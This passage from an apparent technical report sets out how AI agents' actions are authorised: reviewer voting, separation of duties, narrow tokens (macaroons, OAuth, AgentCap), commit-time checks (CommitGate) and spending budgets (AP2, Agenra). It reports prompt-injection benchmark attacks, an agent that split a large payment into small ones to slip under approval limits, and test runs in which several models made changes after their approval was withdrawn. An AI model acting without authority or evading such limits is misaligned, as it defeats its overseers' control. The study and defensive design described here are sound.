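or about 14%. If half of those false refusals also had a shared cause, the figure would be about 10%. Other voting rules give different results for the same three reviewers.

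| Approvals required | Unsafe actions allowed, independent mistakes | Unsafe actions allowed, shared blind spot | Good actions refused, independent mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| Any one | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.01% |

Requiring unanimity seems worthwhile if the approvers make mistakes independently, because it allows 28 times fewer unsafe actions than requiring two approvals out of three. The shared blind spot removes most of that advantage. Unanimity then reduces the unsafe actions allowed only from 5.8% to 5.0%, while the company refuses 20 times as many good actions.

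The difference matters if people have to review every refusal. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unsafe. With the blind spot, unanimity refuses 95 of the unsafe requests and about 1,410 good ones, so about one refusal in 16 is correct. The two-out-of-three rule refuses 94 unsafe requests and 72 good ones, so more than half of its refusals are correct. Under unanimity, reviewers would see so many mistaken refusals that they would learn to click "approve" out of habit.

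A fourth reviewer that also misses 10% but doesn't share the blind spot would cut the 5.0% to about 0.5%. Even one that missed half of all unsafe actions, independently of the others, would cut it to 2.5%, which is lower than any number of reviewers with the same blind spot could reach. So a company with money for one more reviewer should first look for one that uses different evidence. For instance, He and Yu's seven evaluators all read the same record, so a reviewer who telephoned the server's owner might help more than an eighth evaluator would.

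### Separation of duties, vetoes and escalation

Separation of duties means that whoever requests a consequential action can't also approve it. Many accounts departments work this way, with one clerk entering a payment and another releasing it. This practice divides people's jobs according to Saltzer and Schroeder's idea of requiring two keys. In the shop, the agent may request a refund, a staff member approves it, and a manager, who does neither, maintains the refund rule. If the agent could edit the rule, or the staff member could raise the $50 limit, one party would have two of these duties.

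If the staff member told the agent to issue the refund, her approval protects the shop from an agent that does something else, but not from her own error or dishonesty. A second person needs to approve any large refund that she started.

Programs that look separate may not be independent. Coding agents often hand part of a task to a second agent, which receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be. If a reviewer sees only the second agent, everything that agent does seems to have the user's consent. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the instructions at the handoff, when it can still compare them with the user's request. Similarly, two copies of one model in different roles are no better than one approver if the same planted text can sway both.

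Zhong and colleagues built a separation of this kind into a file system called YoloFS. The agent works normally, but its changes stay in a holding area that only the user can commit. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the damage seemed to the agent to serve the task, but the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The user reviews the actual changes once at the end, instead of answering dozens of requests by guessing what a command will do. The method doesn't work for reading a secret, because nobody can undo that, so YoloFS requires approval before such reads.

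A veto, which blocks an action however the other reviewers vote, suits a reviewer that has evidence the others lack and rarely raises a false alarm. If a dependency check wrongly objects to 0.5% of good deletions, giving it a veto blocks at most another 0.5% of them. Giving a veto to a reviewer that wrongly refuses 5% would block up to another 5%, and staff would soon ask for a way around it.

Auto mode has vetoes, which Anthropic calls hard denies. The classifier has instructions never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own vetoes. A veto of this kind is weaker than a gateway with no route to the outside destination, because it works only if the classifier recognises the action.

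Escalation sends a request to someone with more authority or information when the first approvers can't settle it. For example, after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops deciding and asks the user about each action. If no user is present, the program stops. With a false refusal rate of 0.4%, a session containing only good actions would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 actions, so that limit rarely interrupts legitimate work.

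The user is the weak point in escalation, because users approve 97% of the requests they receive, and these requests arrive just after the agent has shown that something may be wrong. An escalation should at least tell the user that a reviewer refused the action and why, so that it doesn't look like another routine prompt. For a serious action, it should go to someone other than the person waiting for the agent to finish.

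### When a person has to approve

At a Washington conference in October 2026, officials disagreed about human approval. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection said a human always has "to be in the loop", according to MeriTalk. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support. He would rather restrict what agents can do, monitor them continuously and have them report back.

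In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian make the best case for Phogat's side. They argue that only the user knows what the user wants, and that a short instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out most of it. No model can work out a fact that nobody has given it, and a reviewing model is open to the same attacks as the agent. They add that, as of April 2026, none of the 21 production systems they examined relied on a model to judge the user's intent. This last point is weaker now, because auto mode's classifier makes that judgement and has become a default. They also concede that constant requests turn users into "OK-button machines".

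The argument about knowledge supports asking people what they want, but it doesn't show that they should approve each command. Auto mode's typical miss is a mistake about consent that the user could settle by answering one question, such as whether "old branches" includes branches that colleagues share. Developers seem to want to be asked. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% wanted the agent to stop when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to stop before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

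Approvers also need enough time for each request. If an agent makes 200 requests a day, reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes 100 minutes, and 30 seconds isn't long enough to find out what a server is for. If rules, staging and an automated reviewer settle all but five, a person could spend ten minutes on each of those five and finish in half the time. Asking people to write the rules doesn't guarantee that they'll have so few requests to review, since the volunteers in Yan's study mostly chose to be asked later.

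| Kind of action | Who should approve it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that someone can fully undo, such as edits to staged files | The user, once, at the end | A mistake costs little until the user commits it |
| Frequent actions that a precise rule covers, such as small refunds | The rule alone | A person would add delay and few catches |
| Frequent actions that depend on context, such as most shell commands | An automated reviewer, with a question to the user when consent is unclear | People approve nearly all of these anyway |
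| Rare actions that are large or irreversible, such as deleting a live database | A person who didn't request it, after the rule and the automated reviewer have passed it | The damage justifies ten minutes of attention |
| Actions that should never happen, such as publishing passwords | Nobody | Any approver can be tricked or tired |

Phogat's view suits the fourth row, and Rojas's view suits the second and third. Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Nobody reviews the frequent actions individually, so their combined effect needs a limit.

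The fourth row rests on less evidence than the others. Anthropic's testers answered a stream of requests about someone else's code, so their results don't show how well an engineer would judge one deletion a week on a system she owns. She would probably do better than 17%. A company could measure her rate by occasionally slipping a dangerous request into her queue, set up to do nothing if approved, and counting how many she refuses, as Anthropic did with its testers.

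## Issuing a narrow permission and checking it at the last moment

In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the gateway carries out the approved request itself, so the agent never needs a credential. That doesn't work in systems where the agent runs its own tools or a broker makes the call from another machine. In those systems, the gateway has to turn the approval into a permission that the service should accept only for the approved action. The permission for the server deletion needs five limits.

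| Limit | For the server | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Terminate | The holder could also open the server to the internet |
| Resource | Server *r* | The holder could delete any server |
| Holder | The agent's current session | Anyone who copied the permission could use it |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | A copy in an old log would still work next year |
| Number of uses | One | Harmless here, but a refund could go out twice |

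A signature can't show how often somebody has already used a permission. To enforce the last limit, the gateway or the service has to record each use.

### What existing credentials can narrow

Most web services accept bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. In 2014, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, in *Macaroons*, described a bearer token that its holder can narrow without asking anyone. Suppose a shop's order service gives an agent a macaroon for orders 100 to 500, and the agent wants to pass on a version that can only read. The service built the macaroon from a secret key *K* and a random number *n*, and each condition, or caveat, *c* adds a link to a chain:

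$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, n), \qquad s_i = \text{HMAC}(s_{i-1}, c_i)$$

HMAC is a hash that nobody can compute without the key. The macaroon contains *n*, the caveats and only the latest value of *s*. The agent adds the caveat "read only" by using that value as the key for the next HMAC in the chain. To remove a caveat, the recipient would have to work back from a later value of *s* to an earlier one, which isn't feasible. The service, which knows *K*, recomputes the chain and checks every caveat against the request.

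A caveat can also require fresh proof from another service. The shop could require proof from the system that records staff approvals, so that a macaroon for refunds would be useless until a staff member approved the refund. The main drawback is that only the order service can verify the macaroon, because nobody else has the key. Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version that avoids this. Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons.

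Many web services use OAuth to let one program act for a user. One of its standards, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. The program names the services it wants to use and the scopes it wants, which are labels such as "read". The request applies every scope to every service, so a program that names the order and payment services and asks for "read" and "write" is asking to write to payments. An authorisation server then decides what to issue under its own policy. The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, and revoking the old token doesn't necessarily revoke the new one.

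Scopes are also too coarse to authorise a single payment. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, replaced the scope label with a structured description. In their main example, a client asks to pay 123.50 euros to Merchant A at a stated account number. The server uses these details to ask the user for consent, and must refuse a request with fields it doesn't recognise.

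He and Yu's broker must check that a credential is no broader than the approval. With these structured requests, that check needs separate code for each service, because Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no general way to tell which of two requests is broader. In one of their examples, permission to write includes permission to read, but another service could treat them as separate rights. The standard also lacks a way for programs to look up which fields a service expects, and Zehavi (2026) proposes one in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*.

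Only the holder of a particular key can use a sender-bound token. In Silverlock's design, this is the second key. Under a standard called DPoP, each request must come with a proof made with that key. The proof covers the web address and the type of request but not the body. If the shop's refund requests all go to one address with the amount in the body, the proof is equally valid for $5 or $500. The gateway still has to finalise the full request before authorising it and then send exactly that request.

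The session policies in He and Yu's prototype can only narrow what a role allows, but AWS documents an exception. A resource such as a storage folder can have its own access policy, which for some kinds of caller can allow an action that the session policy neither allows nor denies. An engineer who reads only the session policy could therefore underestimate what the agent can do.

| Mechanism | What it can narrow | Who can narrow it | Who can verify it |
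|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Anything the service can check | Any holder | The service that issued it |
| OAuth token exchange | Service, scope and expiry | The authorisation server | The service, by a method that depends on the token's format |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Any field the service defines, such as payee and amount | The authorisation server | The authorisation server and the service together |
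| Sender-bound token | The holder | The authorisation server | The service, which checks a proof with each request |
| Cloud session policy | Actions and resources within a role | The program that opens the session | The cloud provider |

A payment permission could combine these mechanisms, using Rich Authorization Requests to specify the payee and amount and a sender-bound token to tie the permission to its holder, as long as the bank supports both.

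### Delegating to a second agent

An agent that hands part of a task to another agent should pass on no more than it has. The gateway can ensure this by taking an intersection. Let *P*₁ be the first agent's permission, *R* what it asks the gateway to give the second agent, and *L* the most that the second agent may ever receive. The second agent's permission is

$$P_2 = P_1 \cap R \cap L$$

Suppose the first agent may read and update orders 100 to 500 until 14:00. It requests permission for the second agent to read orders 400 to 600 until 15:00, and the second agent may itself read any order at any time. The intersection of these three sets of permissions lets the second agent read orders 400 to 500 until 14:00. If it delegates to a third agent, the same calculation starts from this smaller permission. An intersection is never larger than any of the sets in it, so no chain of agents can regain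 the right to update an order.

Silverlock uses the same operation before the first agent starts. The permission for a task is the intersection of an approved template, the rights of the person who started the task and the rights of the agent service, further limited by the resource owner's policy. Renewing the credential can't extend the task's maximum duration or restore a right that the system has removed.

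The calculation protects nothing if the second agent can use its own standing access. If it can read payroll files because another job requires it, the first agent could ask it for salaries and receive them, which is the confused deputy problem again. So the second agent has to act with only the permission it received for this task.

A service also needs to identify which agent is acting, and for whom. With OAuth token exchange, a token can name both the user and the agent, which is called delegation. The standard also allows impersonation, where the service can't distinguish the agent from the user, so its request log would show only the user. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing OAuth specifications don't define a consistent way to describe delegation across different kinds of token.

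Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that OAuth suits chains of agents poorly because a token's contents are fixed when the server issues it. They propose storing each delegation as a relation in a database and evaluating the whole chain at every request, with conditions such as "only inside the corporate network". A company could then end a delegation immediately, but every request would depend on the database being available.

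### AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a system that requires a new permission for each tool call an agent proposes. A policy engine issues the permission only if seven conditions are met, and a separate gateway checks it before the call reaches the tool. The conditions are shown here for a sample banking policy.

| Condition | To send money |
|---|---|
| The agent isn't in a sandbox | Repeated refusals would have put it there |
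| The catalogue lists the requested capability | "send_money" is listed |
| Protected arguments have an acceptable origin | The recipient can't come only from untrusted text |
| The policy permits the declared intent | Paying a bill or sending a payment |
| The agent's trust score is high enough | At least 0.8 |
| The agent holds the prerequisite permissions | Permission to read the balance |
| The agent holds no conflicting permission | None that the policy forbids alongside financial writes |

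The resulting token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. It names the agent, session, action, resource and declared intent, and includes the issue and expiry times, trust score, number of calls, prerequisites, conflict groups and a reference to the log entry. Any program with the engine's public key can verify the signature on these fields, but only the gateway can check whether the permission has been revoked or used up, because it keeps the current records.

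The token's resource field covers bank transfers in general, and the token has no field for the recipient or the amount. So the design relies on trusted software to send the same arguments that the engine checked. A signed token alone wouldn't show which payment the engine had allowed. Adding a digest of the arguments would fix this.

The declared intent adds little, since the agent supplies it. The trust score recovers slowly after a refusal. It starts at 0.8, each refusal cuts it by 30%, and each normal outcome raises it by 1% of the remaining distance to 1. After one refusal the score is 0.56, and the agent needs 79 normal outcomes in a row before it can send money again. One mistaken refusal could keep a bookkeeping agent from sending money for most of a day.

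When an agent passes a permission to another, AgentCap requires

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d$$

When an agent delegates a permission, the action *a* and resource *r* stay the same, the number of calls *b* and the expiry *e* can't increase, and the number of further delegations *d* must fall. An agent with access to a folder therefore can't delegate access to a single file, which is stricter than necessary. The limit on calls may also be too loose. A supervisor with ten calls could satisfy the formula while giving three workers ten calls each, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao don't say whether the workers' calls count against the supervisor's ten.

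They tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks through planted instructions.

| Test | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6%, 5.1% | 73.6%, 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2%, 0% | 75.7%, 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2%, 8.6% | 74.1%, 62.2% |
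| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 65.4% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3 to 12 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run. The researchers wrote the AgentDojo policies from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's own user tasks, then froze them before the test. A company can't read its users' requests in advance, so its policies would probably block more legitimate work.

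The narrow tokens may account for only a small part of the protection. A one-call token doesn't stop an attacker's payment if the engine issues a token for that payment, so the rule about the recipient's origin matters more. In a smaller scenario, a version that limited only the token's lifetime and number of calls allowed eight calls before its allowance ran out, while the full system blocked all three malicious calls. Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o used arguments or data fields that the policy had failed to mark. Others aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls doesn't cover.

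### How much a short lifetime saves

A narrow token limits the damage after the gateway has issued it, for instance if somebody takes over the agent a moment later. If the agent can make *λ* calls a second and the permission lasts *T* seconds and allows *b* uses, the most calls it can make is

$$N = \min(b,\ \lambda T)$$

Limiting how many times a permission can be used helps far more than shortening its lifetime. At ten calls a second, a 300-second permission with no limit on uses allows 3,000 calls, and a 30-second one still allows 300, while a single-use permission allows only one. If the 300-second permission is for deleting server *r*, the 2,999 calls after the first do nothing. But if it is for refunds of up to $50 with no other check, those calls could pay out almost $150,000.

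Single-use permissions have to be renewed constantly, but issuing and verifying the tokens takes little time. AgentCap took a median of 67 microseconds to issue a token and 80 to verify it, or less than half a second for 3,000 tokens. Deciding whether to issue each token takes longer. He and Yu's framework averaged 58.3 milliseconds per decision, so 3,000 decisions made one after another would take almost three minutes. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 25 hours. A company might therefore require a new decision for every payment but let an agent read the product catalogue for an hour on one permission.

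Some services can't accept a permission this narrow. AWS temporary credentials last at least 15 minutes, long enough for 9,000 calls at the same speed unless the session policy adds a shorter limit. A ticketing system may offer only "read and write all tickets". The gateway then has to either refuse that kind of change or keep the broad credential and make each call itself. If it makes the calls, a bug in the gateway could affect every ticket.

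### Approvals that lapse before the effect

Even a single-use permission can be out of date when the agent uses it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, describes an agent that prepares to deploy new software with the owner's approval. The owner then revokes the approval. The software, the target and the specification haven't changed, so a check that covers only those three things still passes, and the service installs the software.

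Checking the approval again just before the deployment leaves less time for it to be revoked unnoticed, but that could still happen between the check and the deployment. Likewise, He and Yu's broker rereads the server's traffic and then sends the deletion to AWS, and a customer could connect in between. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. To prevent it, the component that makes the change has to check and act in one indivisible, or atomic, operation. A database can do this by locking the approval record so that nobody can revoke the approval until the write has finished.

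Santos-Grueiro tested the difference on a workflow with separate approval and ticket services. Checking the approval a second time stopped every write whose approval had already lapsed, but none whose approval lapsed after that check.

His remedy is commit-time authorisation, which requires a complete and current justification at the commit point. The justification has up to five parts:

- a live approval for the exact effect;
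- the facts that the approval depends on, which must still be true;
- any earlier steps, which must have finished;
- a binding between the request and the approved effect;
- a route to the service that nobody has cancelled.

Every effect needs the approval and the binding, and a company's policy determines which of the others it also needs. If an effect has two complete justifications and one lapses, the other is enough.

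### Why two half-valid approvals don't make one

Suppose a support agent wants to change the status of ticket 42. A manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Somebody edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for the new version, then revokes it but forgets to revoke approval 3.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | A mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the approval live? | Yes | No | Yes, from approval 3 |
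| Is the version current? | No, it names version 7 | Yes, it names version 8 | Yes, from approval 4 |
| Should the change go through? | No | No | No |

A gateway that checks each requirement separately would correctly find a live approval and a current version, both with genuine signatures, and would allow the change. But the manager has revoked the only approval she gave for version 8.

The error is in the order of two logical steps. Let *J* stand for a justification and *k* for a requirement. The faulty check asks whether each requirement is met by some justification, while the correct one asks whether a single justification meets them all:

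$$\text{faulty: } \forall k\ \exists J:\ J \text{ meets } k \qquad\qquad \text{correct: } \exists J\ \forall k:\ J \text{ meets } k$$

Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, enforces the correct version by having every service sign its fact together with the identifier of one justification. If the version from approval 4 is combined with approval 3, the identifiers don't match and CommitGate rejects the combination. He proved in Lean that any justification the system accepts contains a live approval for the current version, provided the services issue these facts honestly and never reuse an identifier. He constructed the mixed case himself and doesn't report it happening in any product.

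### Evidence from products and agents

Real products have had simpler failures. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, all for flaws that the vendors have since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product did. For example, OpenClaw showed users a command without some of its arguments. These are failures of binding, and a later check would have helped only if it also compared the exact effect with what was approved.

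In the other five, an approval remained valid after what it covered had changed. OpenClaw would run a script that a user had approved even if someone had since rewritten it. These five are the direct evidence for checking at the last moment. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw alone, so we can't tell from them how common either failure is.

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice that an approval had lapsed. Five models were given 18 tasks on simulated services, with a prompt that allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of its conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received either no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the status. The table shows how often the agent still completed the task with an unauthorised change, out of 36 runs unless otherwise stated.

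| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some of the runs. The "no signal" column is partly unfair to the models, since in some runs no tool could have revealed the change. When a tool could have revealed it, the models still completed more than half of the tasks without authority. Only GPT-5.6 Sol consistently used a status tool when given one. The notices worked well for the three strongest models, so it is worth telling an agent when an approval has been revoked.

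Sometimes the agent has no chance to detect a change. LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, pauses for approval and then runs the approved call without checking again or calling the model in between. In 23 runs where the owner changed something during that pause, LangChain carried out all 28 pending writes without authority. With CommitGate attached, it carried out none.

The most realistic test used OpenHands, a coding agent, to fix two old bugs in a real software library and publish the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each ran both tasks twice, for a total of 12 runs. The owner silently revoked permission to publish to production. All 12 unauthorised versions went into production when the service checked only that the code's target was unchanged, but none did when it also checked the approval as part of the write.

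Both results follow from how the service worked, so they are weak evidence about the models. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In 11 of the 12 protected runs, the agent published to a separate staging area, which had its own approval and was the fallback given in the instructions. In the other run, it stopped. A late refusal therefore doesn't have to waste the work, provided somebody has approved an alternative.

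### Delay, and approvals held by another service

A database can lock an approval that it stores itself, but a different service often stores the approvals. In that case, CommitGate requests a reservation from the approval service. A reservation is a single-use permission that covers one exact effect and has its own expiry. The service that performs the write uses up the reservation in the same operation.

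The reservation remains valid even if the owner revokes the approval, which brings back a small version of the original problem. In a test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired after tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11, and the reservation still worked at tick 12. A company that needs revocation to take effect immediately would have to let the approval service cancel reservations or make both services commit together.

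A short expiry limits this risk but also blocks valid writes. With a limit of 100 milliseconds and 16 workers sharing one client program, almost no writes succeeded, because the median reservation waited 342 milliseconds before use. Giving each worker its own process raised the success rate to more than 95% when the workers wrote to different tickets. When all 16 wrote to the same ticket and reservations lasted a second or more, only one write in 16 succeeded in every setup, because the first write changed the ticket's version and invalidated the other 15 approvals.

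Compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy and used the same reservations, CommitGate added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check and less than a millisecond on average to the whole process, which took 47 to 57 milliseconds. These differences don't measure how much time a service with no such check would take to run one. Issuing and using the reservation took up most of the 47 to 57 milliseconds.

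### What commit-time authorisation excludes

The guarantee holds only if the approval service issues correct approvals. If the service signs an approval that nobody gave, or attaches the wrong ticket version to a real one, CommitGate accepts the result. As with any gateway, the guarantee covers only effects that pass through the protected service. CommitGate also cannot take back information that the agent read before the owner revoked access, such as the salaries in a file.

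The policy also has to list every fact that matters. If nobody lists the server's role as a standby, the service will delete the server with a complete and current justification. Listing too many facts makes the system refuse valid actions. In the LangChain tests, each approval depended on the version number of the whole ticket, so the system refused valid writes after somebody edited an unrelated field. In another test, approvals that depended only on relevant facts allowed all nine harmless changes, while approvals tied to a counter for the whole service allowed none.

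## Limiting what many permitted actions do together

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers and has the gateway refuse any payment above $200. An agent that wants to send $5,000 to one account can make 25 payments of $200, and each payment obeys the rule. The gateway could check the approval, the facts and the permission at the commit point every time, and the company would still lose $5,000. A limit of *c* on each of *n* actions guarantees only that

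$$\text{total} \le n \times c$$

and *n* keeps growing for as long as the agent runs.

A limit per period slows the agent's spending but doesn't cap the total. If the gateway allows at most $200 every ten minutes, the agent can still spend $28,800 a day (144 periods × $200), or $864,000 in 30 days. The company therefore also needs a limit for the whole task. If the task is to pay invoices worth $1,200, a task limit of $1,200 applies however long the agent runs.

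If the gateway resets its payment counter at fixed times, the agent can spend twice the limit within seconds. For example, if the counter resets at 10:00 and 10:10, the agent can pay $200 just before 10:10 and another $200 a second later. The gateway can prevent this with a sliding window, adding up the payments made in the ten minutes before each request, but it then has to store the time of every recent payment.

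Kodathala and colleagues tested an agent that split a large payment into pieces too small to need approval. The attack succeeded in every trial without an aggregate limit and in none with one. By default, their gateway allows a user's agents five changes or $200 in ten minutes. Beyond that, it requires a new approval from the user, even if a standing permission covers the action. An agent that paid a familiar supplier slightly less than $200 every ten minutes would presumably never trigger this requirement.

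### What a cumulative budget has to count

Before each payment, the gateway compares the budget *B* with three amounts: what the agent has spent (*s*), what it has committed but not yet paid (*r*) and what it is now requesting (*a*). It allows the payment only if

$$s + r + a \le B$$

The payments provider Dakota counts each scheduled payment against the budget for the period in which it falls due. Suppose an agent's budget for the month is $1,000, it has spent $600, and another $300 will go out on Friday. The agent can spend only $100 more. A counter that ignored the scheduled payment would allow $400 today, and if the agent spent it all, Friday's payment would put it $300 over budget. Dakota also has separate caps for each payee and for the agent as a whole, because an agent could stay within every payee's cap and still exceed the overall one.

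After a payment request times out, the gateway may have no confirmation of whether the money moved. If it restores the amount to the budget, a second attempt could pay the supplier twice. If it doesn't, a few timeouts could use up the budget without paying anyone. It is safer to leave the budget charged until the payment processor confirms the failure, so somebody has to reconcile the gateway's records with the processor's.

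The counter also has to cover every session and agent that can spend the money. If each session has its own counter, an agent can get a fresh budget by opening a new session. If each agent has its own, an agent can pass the work to another agent. A single shared counter can fail in the same way as the double refund, because three agents might each read that $400 of a $500 budget is gone and then each pay $100. The gateway therefore has to check and update the counter in one atomic operation. Every agent then depends on that counter, so an outage stops all payments.

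The company could instead divide the $500 in advance and give five agents $100 each. The agents would no longer need to coordinate, but one with a $150 invoice couldn't pay it even if the other four had spent nothing.

Deletions and public posts have no obvious dollar value, so the company has to limit their number. A low rate limit on irreversible actions gives people time to notice a mistake. If an agent may delete two servers an hour and staff notice a wrong deletion within three hours, the company loses about six servers. Without a limit, an agent making ten calls a second could delete all 450 servers in 45 seconds. But the limit also means a legitimate clean-up of 60 test servers takes 30 hours, unless a person approves the batch.

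Some harms depend on which actions are combined rather than how many there are. A company can lose either its live database or its standby server and still have the data, but not both. A limit of two deletions an hour would allow an agent to delete both, so the company needs a rule about what must remain, such as "at least one copy of the data". Here too, the gateway must handle the requests one at a time.

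Other harms depend on the order of actions. Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a certain file covers one such sequence, but somebody has to think of each harmful sequence in advance.

AgentCap, which forbids agents from holding certain permissions together, includes a program that checks a policy before anyone installs it. According to Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, the program reports when an agent could have both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. It also reports legitimate tasks that the prohibitions make impossible. In their banking policy, it found a permission that no agent could obtain.

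### Budgets in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The protocol is built on mandates, signed records of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it, including the credential provider, which releases the payment details.

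If the user is present, they see the final purchase and sign a "closed" mandate for exactly that purchase. If not, they sign an "open" mandate in advance, which lists constraints and includes the agent's public key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a request for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check that the closed mandate fits the open one. They must use ordinary code for this check, even if they use language models elsewhere.

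An open Payment Mandate can restrict the payee, the amount of each payment, the number and frequency of payments, and their total. Suppose a user allows payments of up to $300 and a total budget of $500, and the agent makes two payments of $300. Each is within the limit for a single payment. Whether the second one passes depends on *u*, the amount already used:

$$u + a \le B$$

If somebody stored the first payment, *u* is 300, the sum is 600 and the check fails. Otherwise, *u* is 0, the sum is 300 and the check passes. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's reference implementation takes *u* from whoever calls the check, so the budget limits total spending only if the integrator, the company that builds AP2 into its own system, stores and adds up past payments. The user's signature can't solve this because the user signed before either payment.

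AP2's *Payment Mandate* states that evaluating the budget requires tracking earlier uses of the open mandate. But a developer can implement the rest of the protocol without this tracking. Farigate's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify*, which is vendor documentation, describes a gate that records AP2's budget and recurrence constraints as evidence but doesn't enforce them yet. This is one product, so it doesn't show how common the gap is.

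The credential provider is probably the best place for the counter, since a merchant sees only its own sales. But if the mandate allows cards from two providers, those providers would have to share the counter.

AP2 also prohibits using one open mandate for several purchases. The shopping agent must not present a further open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. But this rule is addressed to the agent, which the specification treats as a potential attacker, so a payment company that wants this protection has to keep its own record of which mandates the agent has used. For shopping lists, AP2 doesn't yet support splitting one open mandate across several orders, and according to the documentation, any extension would have to prevent duplicate orders. The current version also doesn't cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

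### When a wider permission breaks a task

When permissions can run out, changing them has surprising effects. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for such permissions and a gateway that enforces them. Each permission has a quota, and the gateway deducts each request from the first permission on the list that matches it and has some quota left. It deducts the quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails.

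Suppose an agent has to delete server A and then server B. Its first permission allows one deletion of B, and its second allows one deletion of A. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either server.

| Request | Original permissions | After the first permission is widened |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | Uses the second permission | Uses the first permission |
| Then delete B | Uses the first permission | Refused, because only a permission for A is left |
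| Delete A twice (not intended) | Second attempt refused | Both attempts allowed |

The wider permission breaks the legitimate task and allows an action the original policy ruled out. Testing single requests would not reveal either problem, since the new policy still allows one deletion of A and one of B. The last row also shows that a quota on each permission doesn't limit the total, since two permissions that each allow one deletion of A together allow two.

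No rule for choosing which permission to count an action against can fix this in general. Suppose one permission can be used once, for A or B, another can be used once, for A or C, and the agent starts by requesting A. If the gateway counts A against the first permission, a later request for B fails. If it counts A against the second, a later request for C fails. Both tasks start with the same request, so the gateway has no basis for choosing which permission to save. Barth and Mitchell proved this in 2006 for digital media licences. When Shivakumar and colleagues replayed one of their examples, widening a licence increased the number of permitted sequences of up to two plays from 11 to 15 but ruled out one of the original 11.

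Agenra's main proofs concern such revisions. Lean has checked that every sequence of actions allowed under the old permissions stays allowed if the administrator only increases quotas, adds permissions at the end of the list, or reorders permissions that don't overlap. For some other changes, a program proposes how to match every charge under the old permissions with one under the new, and Lean checks that the match always holds. The proofs assume that the gateway handles one call at a time and that services return the same results under both policies. The Python code that connects Lean to the tools must still be trusted.

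The researchers wrote 51 revisions to test the method. It certified all 21 that kept every legitimate task working and none of the 30 that broke a task. The researchers chose the revisions themselves, so the test doesn't show how often the method would succeed on changes companies make.

A certified revision can still be unsafe. In one test application, an agent may email a report once. Raising that quota to two preserves every old task, so Lean certifies the change, but the agent can now send the report twice. The company has to check separately that the new policy doesn't allow too much. Agenra can search for forbidden sequences, but the search time rises steeply with their length. For the email application, searching sequences of up to six events took 0.8 seconds, and searching those of up to eight took 154 seconds.

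In trials with live agents, Agenra reduced one Qwen model's unauthorised emails from 15 in 20 runs to none, but a guard that the researchers wrote by hand did the same. The case for Agenra therefore rests mainly on its checks of revisions.

### When nobody can decide whether a right will leak

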